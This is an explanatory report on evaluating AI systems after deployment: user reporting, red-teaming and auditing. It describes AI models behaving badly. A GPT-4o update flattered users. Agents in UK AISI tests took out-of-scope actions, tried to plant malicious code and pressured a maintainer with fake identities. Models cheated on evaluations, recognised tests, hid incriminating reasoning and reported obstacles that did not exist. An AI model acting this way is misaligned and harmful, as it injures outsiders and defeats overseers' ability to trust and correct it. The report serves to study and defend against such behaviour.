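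No user sees every other user's choices. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) extends the result to people who see only their neighbours' choices in a network, provided that information can eventually travel from anyone to anyone else. If each private signal is right 90 per cent of the time, a network of any size learns at most ten times as fast as one person. A society of 1,000 people therefore loses at least 99 per cent of its information. The proof is by contradiction. If people learned faster than this, their neighbours' choices would become so reliable that people would ignore their own signals, and their choices would stop adding information.

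Agreeing on a better way of choosing can help users learn only up to a point, as Brandl (2025) shows in *The Social Learning Barrier*. Whatever rules people follow, the slowest learner's rate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on group size. People must usually follow the consensus to avoid mistakes, but they must sometimes act on their own conflicting signals to inform others.

Brandl also considers rational people who see their neighbours' signals as well as their choices. The size of the largest neighbourhood then limits how fast anyone learns. For AI, this suggests that telling friends and colleagues about a bad answer helps, but much less than posting it where every user can see it.

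### An experiment with coloured balls

In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how people learn from one another, with 606 participants in 31 sessions. An urn held ten balls, six of one colour and four of the other. In each of 20 rounds, participants guessed the majority colour and then each saw a ball drawn at random and put back. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid $20 for a correct guess in it or $5 for a wrong one. Some participants saw only their own draws. Others also saw their group's guesses, its draws, or both.

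Seeing other people's guesses made participants more accurate. Participants in groups of eight who saw the others' guesses but not their draws were right more often in round 13 than lone participants were in round 20. Those who saw the group's draws did even better.

When participants could see both draws and guesses, those in groups of eight were right 10 per cent more often than those in groups of four. Group size made no significant difference when participants could see only guesses. The experiment had no groups of four that saw draws without guesses, so it doesn't show how much group size matters when people share their evidence but not their guesses.

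This fits the theory only loosely. The theorems concern the long run, while the games lasted 20 rounds. In a simulation by Agranov and colleagues, ideal reasoners who saw only guesses were right in the last round 90 per cent of the time in groups of eight and 86 per cent in groups of four. Larger groups should therefore have had a small advantage even without shared evidence, but the real participants didn't show one.

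Participants who saw other people's guesses as well as the draws were correct about 5 per cent more often than those who saw only the draws, even though the guesses gave them no further information about the urn. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and easy to miscount. This suggests that a public file of AI failures would be more useful if readers could also see what other people had concluded from it.

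### Where AI systems depart from the models

All these results assume that the truth stays fixed and that each person's signals are independent from one period to the next. Developers keep changing deployed AI systems, so neither assumption holds for them. Developers also choose how carefully to build and run a system, perhaps depending on who is watching, and representing that choice requires a different kind of model.

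Users' experiences are also correlated, because a bad update reaches all of them at once, and this limits what even full sharing can achieve. If the correlation were only 0.01, reports from 10,000 users would provide as much information as about 99 independent reports (own arithmetic, using the design effect).

In the economists' models, people keep receiving signals whatever they choose, whereas someone who stops using an assistant learns little more about it. Everyone in the models is also trying to answer the same question, but real users want different things from an assistant, and one that drafts good English contracts may give poor medical advice in Kiswahili. On the other hand, users talk to one another and post examples online, so they aren't limited to watching each other's choices.

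The theory therefore suggests only that an AI product's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, and that sharing the evidence behind people's choices can teach the public more than adding users does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

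Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers' impressions on the basis of the automated evaluations and A/B tests.

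After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

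OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Much like a choice in the economists' models, a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply but not why, so it doesn't distinguish users who were flattered from those who were well informed.

The complaints users posted online contained much more. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe posts in which ChatGPT supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. They think that OpenAI noticed because so many people posted about the same problem, and that likes and reposts were a crude way of adding the complaints together. OpenAI mentions user feedback in its own account but doesn't say how much came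 from public posts, so the researchers' explanation is plausible but unproven.

Dai and colleagues also point out that this was a lucky case. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone, and the examples were often funny or shocking enough to spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but didn't lead to as quick a response, surely in part because OpenAI couldn't fix the problem by restoring an old version. Dai and colleagues suspect another reason was that each story seemed to be about one person, which made the pattern hard to see.

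### What a useful report contains

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system often doesn't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. People who found a flaw that affected several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each.

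An engineer can do little with a report that contains only the sentence "ChatGPT gave me dangerous advice", even if it's true. The table lists details that the experts asked for and others that Dai and colleagues suggest.

| What to include | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Model, version and mode | Identifies the system, which may since have changed |
| Access channel (website, app, programming interface or another company's product) | The same model can behave differently in each |
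| Date and location | Links the report to an update and to local law |
| The request and the reply, preferably in full | Lets others judge the failure for themselves |
| Steps to reproduce it, and how often it recurs | Separates a repeatable flaw from a single bad reply |
| Whether it happened in one exchange or over weeks | Some harms appear only in long use |
| Who was harmed, and how | Helps the recipient decide what to deal with first |
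| Whether the flaw is already public | Shows how urgent a fix is |

Because few users will fill in a long form, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' open-source reporting tool, requires only six fields, though it offers up to 30. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be illegal, so the tool directs those users to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report. Everyone else can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

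FLARE-AI doesn't keep a public collection of reports, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A report therefore becomes public only if the reporter or another recipient, such as a public incident database, publishes it. It is not yet known whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. So far, its creators have asked security researchers to try reporting real flaws with early versions, and have fixed the difficulties that came up.

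### Adding reports together

Even good reports can sit unread in a database. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. They knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that did all three. Most AI incident databases collect news stories about many different systems, so it is hard to learn much from them about any one system.

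Vaccine safety provides a model. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Its analysts look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and don't treat a single report as proof that the vaccine caused harm. In the early months of COVID-19 vaccination, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had compared demographic groups from the start.

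The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond. This may help the person who complained. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has come from analysing them together.

An administrator could be the developer, a business customer or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but can also ignore or hide what it learns. A customer such as a hospital can't repair a vendor's product but can change how its own staff use it. One hospital system has collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. In a preliminary analysis, Dai and other researchers found types of error that might affect patients' safety. An outside body can publish its findings and pressure the developer,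 but it sees little beyond the reports, and many such projects run out of money.

Outside pressure doesn't always produce a visible result. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

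### Biased, repeated and false reports

The most serious objection to user reports is selection bias, because people who report a problem are not a random sample of users. Suppose 50 out of 100,000 users report a failure. If one affected user in 100 reports it, the failure has affected 5 per cent of users. If half of them do, it has affected only 0.1 per cent. Readers can't tell which is true from the number of reports alone. Analysing conversation logs can help, because they show how many people used the system and what for.

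Administrators can still learn from differences between groups if they are willing to assume a limit on how much reporting habits vary. For example, Dai and some of the same colleagues designed a test for a bank's loan algorithm that assumes such a limit. The test is sequential, like the anytime-valid tests that auditors use. Suppose members of one group report unfair treatment six times as often as members of another, and we assume that neither group is more than three times as likely as the other to report it when it happens. Unfair treatment must then be at least twice as common in the first group (own arithmetic). This conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which an administrator can check by contacting a random sample of people who didn't report anything.

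Comparisons over time are less reliable, because publicity can change how many people complain. A newspaper story about a flaw may double that week's reports even though the system hasn't changed.

If 200 people independently run into the same flaw, their reports are evidence that it is common, so a database administrator shouldn't simply delete them as duplicates. But 200 people forwarding the same screenshot provide only one observation. One person's report may also reach several databases, especially through a tool such as FLARE-AI that makes this easy, and anyone who combines the databases could count it several times. The administrator therefore needs to trace reports to the original event, using transcripts, dates and a common report number where possible.

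Showing people the latest totals may encourage them to contribute, but it also gives them an idea of what to complain about. Their reports then begin to follow other people's. An administrator could avoid some of this by asking people to describe their experience before they see anyone else's.

Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which crowds post hostile reviews to damage a product, and users of moderated services often complain when a filter blocks explicit material. False reports matter most when they outnumber genuine ones. Suppose a developer gets 20 false reports in an average week, and a real flaw would add five genuine ones a week. Someone who started at even odds that the flaw exists would need about eight weeks of totals to reach odds of 99 to 1. If checks removed nine in ten of the false reports and none of the genuine ones,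 they would need a little over a week (own arithmetic, assuming that reports arrive at random). It is therefore worth asking for steps to reproduce a failure, even though some people will give up on the form.

There is no similar remedy for failures that users don't notice. In OpenAI's A/B test, people seemed to like the sycophantic model, and someone who believes a wrong death toll has no reason to report it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works well.

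## Red-teaming: searching for failures

Red-teamers look for failures that users haven't noticed or triggered yet. They choose inputs likely to cause failures, so they can find a rare one much faster than a tester who samples ordinary questions at random.

### Planning and running a search

A red team first decides which harm to look for and what counts as a failure. For the clinic's medicines assistant, a failure might be any answer that recommends more than the maximum daily dose. An agent that acts over many steps may need a finer scale than pass or fail. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a UK AISI report (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), divides one kind of misconduct into five stages, from researching an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code, so readers can see how far each model went.

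The team also specifies which model version, instructions, tools and safeguards to test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested the company's models for cyber and biological dangers both with and without safety measures. Tests with safeguards assess the product, while tests without them assess what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

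The number of attempts affects the result as much as the configuration does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in material it was reading, up from 96.23 per cent. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 19 per cent of the time at the new rate, compared with 98 per cent at the old one (own arithmetic). A report that leaves out the number of attempts is therefore hard to interpret.

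People and automated agents then search for failures. A pharmacist knows which questions a tired nurse might ask, and an agent can try thousands of variations overnight. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people attack a shopping assistant on their own and with AI help. AI help raised the average share of successful attacks from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent and led each person to try a wider range of attacks, although its suggestions could also narrow what they tried next. Participants often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change.

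Someone has to read the transcript and confirm that the failure is real. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so even a solved task may not show that a model has the capability being tested. The team then repeats the attempt under the same conditions. A failure that occurs in 5 per cent of attempts has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 repeats (own arithmetic), so the original transcript and settings are worth keeping even if the failure does not reappear at first.

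The final report should state what the team searched for, how it searched, its budget, what it found, and how often each failure recurred. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered and to be able to rerun successful attacks after a fix. The practitioners also thought the auditing agents needed testing.

### What success and failure teach

Once a team has reproduced a failure, later trials in which it doesn't occur can show that it is rare in the tested configuration, but not that it is impossible.

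A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a clinic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its assistant has a certain flaw, and a 20 per cent chance that a red team would find the flaw if it existed. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a flaw falls only to about 44 per cent. If the team had a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent (own arithmetic).

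A search that is strong against one system can be weak against another. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time UK AISI's red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A one-hour search would have exposed the older model but could easily have missed the flaw in the newer one. UK AISI still found a way to bypass the safety rules of every system it tested.

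Testers can estimate how strong a search is by running it on a system with a flaw that is already known or that colleagues have planted. If the search misses the flaw, finding nothing in another system is weak evidence that the system has no flaws. The check is imperfect because a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unexpected one.

The shopping assistant experiment also shows why the attack success rate doesn't measure how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. The rate more than tripled because the attackers had help; the assistant had not become worse. A customer who wants to know how often shoppers get bad advice has to test the assistant on a sample of shoppers' questions.

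### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

One of the clearest demonstrations that a failure was possible came from a test meant to measure something else. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation of how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. The testers had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

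In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent (own arithmetic, using Wilson's method). The real uncertainty is greater, because the interval assumes independent runs of the same kind, and these runs were not fully independent. Some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its permitted scope.

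The pooled rate also averages over large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The total therefore depends on the mix of models tested.

UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The agents were attempting very hard hacking tasks, with no explicit instruction against using the internet in this way, so the 8.2 per cent figure isn't an estimate of the risk to someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday.

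### Searching for the same failure elsewhere

After the incident, UK AISI researchers looked for the same behaviour in other models. Souly and colleagues generated 100 scenarios in which an agent faced a difficult hacking challenge, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. They ran each scenario five times. Other language models simulated the agent's actions on the outside world, so no action could reach a real person.

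Researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra before its release found that it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2 and 6.3 per cent and calls these completed attacks, but the researchers counted attempted deliveries.

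If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 500 runs would provide about as much information as 167 independent runs, and the margin of error for Astra would be 7 percentage points instead of 4 (this report's calculation). Even then, the 23-point gap between the models would be too large to attribute to chance.

The 29.2 per cent still doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the researchers asked for scenarios likely to bring it out. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had produced the behaviour most often in early tests, Astra attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. A business that uses agents should state such limits, but it can't rely on them alone.

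*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later compared eight models in the same kind of simulation. Its rates for Astra and Sol differ slightly from those in the earlier report.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
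| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons for holding back. The same search had also found the failure very often in Mythos 5, so finding none in Opus 5.5 is better evidence than a clean result from an untried search, provided that Opus 5.5 didn't recognise the test.

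Asking a model what it would do can miss failures that a search would find. The researchers resumed the July attack in a simulation, after adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when left to continue the task. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

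### Testing with the safeguards off

In both the July runs and the simulations, UK AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The results therefore describe the models, not the products the public uses. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what Astra did.

If the classifiers had stopped 95 per cent of its attempts, about 1.5 per cent of runs would still have included one that wasn't stopped (own arithmetic). The researchers didn't measure the share that the classifiers would have stopped, and a figure from other attacks wouldn't establish that share, because a classifier may recognise some attacks better than others. Running the same scenarios again with the safeguards on would measure it directly.

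Tests without safeguards matter most to people who run models without them, such as developers' own researchers and trusted evaluators. These tests also show customers how much depends on the safeguards. If a safeguard such as a classifier breaks, the problem is smaller when the model almost never attacks outsiders than when it attacks them in a third of difficult tasks.

### From test results to rates in real use

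A model may pass 1,000 tests and still fail regularly once people send it a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method meant to predict such failures from small tests. For each test prompt, the method estimates the probability that the model will respond with a particular harmful behaviour. These probabilities differ between prompts even if the behaviour never appears during the test, and the highest one rises predictably as the number of prompts grows.

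If p is the probability that the worst prompt in a sample produces the harmful behaviour, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the sample size. For example, if p is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst of 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in sample size, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the harmful behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

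Jones and colleagues found that they could make useful forecasts of failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that prompts in real use resemble the test prompts, so it can't account for a new use of the product or an attacker who learns from earlier failures. The forecast may also be far too low if the model recognised the test prompts as tests.

Developers can replay real conversations instead of inventing realistic prompts. They remove personal details, give the new model each conversation up to a certain point, and grade what it does next. If the conversations are a random sample, the failure rate applies to that kind of use, at least for the next reply. Longer replays are less reliable because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. With agents, somebody also has to simulate the websites and files that the original agent used.

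OpenAI did something close to this before it released Astra, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If flags are independent, a fall from 20 to 10 could be luck, but a fall from 200 to 100 almost certainly would not be (own arithmetic).

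Astra thus did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation and much worse in UK AISI's. Apart from differences in grading, both results could be correct, because OpenAI used everyday programming tasks and UK AISI used situations designed to tempt the model. Suppose Sol misbehaves in one ordinary task in 1,000 and Astra in one in 2,000, while both behave in tempting situations as they did in UK AISI's first report. Astra would then misbehave more often overall if more than about 0.2 per cent of tasks were tempting (own arithmetic). A buyer would need to know how often its own agents face such situations.

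Even real conversations don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use if someone selected them for difficulty. OpenAI tests its models on difficult examples drawn from real use, and its system card warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness, which can make a test understate risk, from simulation awareness, which can make it overstate risk. A model with simulation awareness recognises that its surroundings are artificial and may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

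In 89 per cent of runs, Astra stated in its written reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Its high attack rate may therefore be partly due to the simulation. However, Souly and colleagues point out that the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real, and that it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also reported errors that didn't exist, once because it miscounted the characters in a file's digital fingerprint. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is real can still do harm if it is mistaken, and in July Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated while it was attacking them.

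Evaluation awareness is harder to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent figure may be too low, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything it recognises. The 45 per cent figure may be too high, because being asked about the test's purpose prompts the model to think about it.

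Newer Anthropic models showed much more of this awareness than Mythos 5 and attacked far less often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Reading models' reasoning may also become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

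Evaluation awareness also increases the number of trials a tester needs. Suppose a model recognises a share d of tests and never fails those, but in the rest fails at the same rate p as in real use. Each trial then reveals a failure with probability (1−d)p instead of p, so by the rule of three, n trials without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/(n(1−d)).

| Share of tests recognised | Bound after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
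|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.18% | about 5,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 15,000 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 60,000 |

A tester who ignored recognition would claim a bound of 0.1 per cent in every row, but when d is 0.8, the true rate could be five times as high.

The formula also assumes that the model recognises dangerous tests no more easily than harmless ones. Suppose only a tenth of the tests would tempt it to misbehave, and it recognises all of those and no others. Then d is 0.1 and the formula gives a bound of 0.11 per cent, but the clean trials provide no evidence about how the model responds to temptation.

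Testers can lower d by making tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the model that ran their simulation extra tools and let it go back and correct its mistakes, but Astra's reasoning shows that much of this work remains. Replay should help because its prompts come from real users, although a model may still notice a simulated website. OpenAI said in a correction to the Astra system card on 9 September 2026 that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

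### Cost, duration and privacy

Red-teaming can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months. A clinic's staff could try 200 awkward questions in a day, while experts needed several hours to find one general way round a recent model's safeguards. Tests of agents take longer to prepare. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts.

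Running the test cost far less than paying the people who built the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dozen typical runs of the newer model would cost about $2,000. However, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

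Testing on long tasks becomes expensive when the tester wants to put an upper limit on how often a rare failure occurs. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. If the model recognises four in five tests as tests, the tester would need 15,000 runs, which would cost $2.5 million (both totals are own arithmetic). UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

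Red-teaming uses invented prompts, so it doesn't expose users' conversations and is easier to arrange than any method that uses real logs, such as replay. Park and colleagues note that red-teamers may suffer from reading harmful material and having to think up more of it. The July incident showed that outsiders can also be at risk if agents have live internet access. UK AISI now requires a justification for such access and is building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

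## Auditing: what access, data and computing power buy

Red-teamers can report whatever failures they find, but an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is enough to decide whether a particular claim is true, so she starts by asking what evidence would show it to be false.

Suppose a developer says that its safety filter blocks 95 per cent of requests for help with hacking. If the model behind the filter refuses 90 per cent of these requests by itself, and the filter stops only half of the rest, the product still blocks 95 per cent (own arithmetic). An auditor who could use only the public product would see the promised figure and wrongly conclude that the filter works as described. To test the filter, she needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

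She also has to decide beforehand what result would refute the claim. If 40 out of 400 requests get past the filter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 7 to 13 per cent, which excludes the promised 5 per cent (own calculation, Wilson's method). Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, so that nobody can choose a standard to fit the findings. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

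The table gives some other claims. Most of the checks are ones that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one answer in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose | Too many dangerous answers in a sample of realistic questions | Ordinary use of the product |
| The version you tested is the version we serve | Statistical differences between the two versions' replies | Queries to both versions |
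| We ran the tests that our system card describes | A repeat of the tests that gives a clearly different result | The test materials and the same model version |
| We followed our release procedure | Missing approvals, or staff who describe a different process | Decision records and interviews |
| We have no large models that you don't know about | Computing use that the company can't explain | Records of how it used its hardware |

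### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator gets. It combines all three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before. Developers and evaluators often use "access" to mean only access to the model.

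| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | The system prompt, the tools available, a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each reply, and the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the internal tests and settings used in the product | At least 20 working days |
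| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal states, which the evaluator can read and change, and the filters themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more than a paying customer gets. It would be enough to test the hacking filter, for example.

AL2 lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer queries. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator has to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If she can read the probability that the model assigned to that word, one query is enough (own arithmetic). Training the model further can also reveal abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden.

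AL3 lets an evaluator look for problems that may never appear in sampled replies, such as a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The evidence that these methods work came from models that anyone can download.

The levels are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code does say that 20 working days are appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having so little time also makes the other kinds of access less useful, since an evaluator can't both read hundreds of internal transcripts and design new tests in a week.

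### Four levels of assurance

An access level describes only what an evaluator received, whereas Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to tell readers how far to trust her conclusion.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
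| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results that the company has picked to look good | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

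The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they rely heavily on the company's own statements. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's internal tests, read decision records and interview staff, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can examine any system or decision. AAL-4 is for companies that may be determined to cheat, so auditors inspect hardware and make unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

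They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become possible within months, described AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and called AAL-4 infeasible for now. The costs are loose estimates. Several of the researchers work for organisations that carry out evaluations, which gives them an interest in the demand for audits.

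An audit can be correct about everything it covers and still give the wrong impression of the company. The auditor may overlook a riskier internal model, or may confirm that the public interface is secure without noticing that the model's weights are on a poorly protected server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Longer audits with a wider scope reduce this risk but cost more, so the company and the auditor need to know how much each kind of access would improve the results.

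### Trading access for data or computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a way to measure by experiment how access, data and computing power affect an audit. Earlier studies had mostly looked at these factors separately. In one study they cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a small trained neural network, called a probe. The probe receives the information an auditor would have about the model under test and gives a verdict, which the researchers compare with the truth.

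They varied data, compute and access together. Data is the number of queries, compute is the size of the probe, measured in adjustable numbers, and access is how far into the model the probe can read. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The last layer produces a score and then a prediction. The probe with the least access read only the prediction. Others also read the score, and those with still more access read hidden layers too, starting with the one nearest the output.

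Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of resources, 64 times each with different random choices. They drew contour lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects a combination of little access and many queries to one of more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. Other probe designs might do better with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. But the contours show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate how well a typical run performs for each combination.

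#### Estimating a fairness gap

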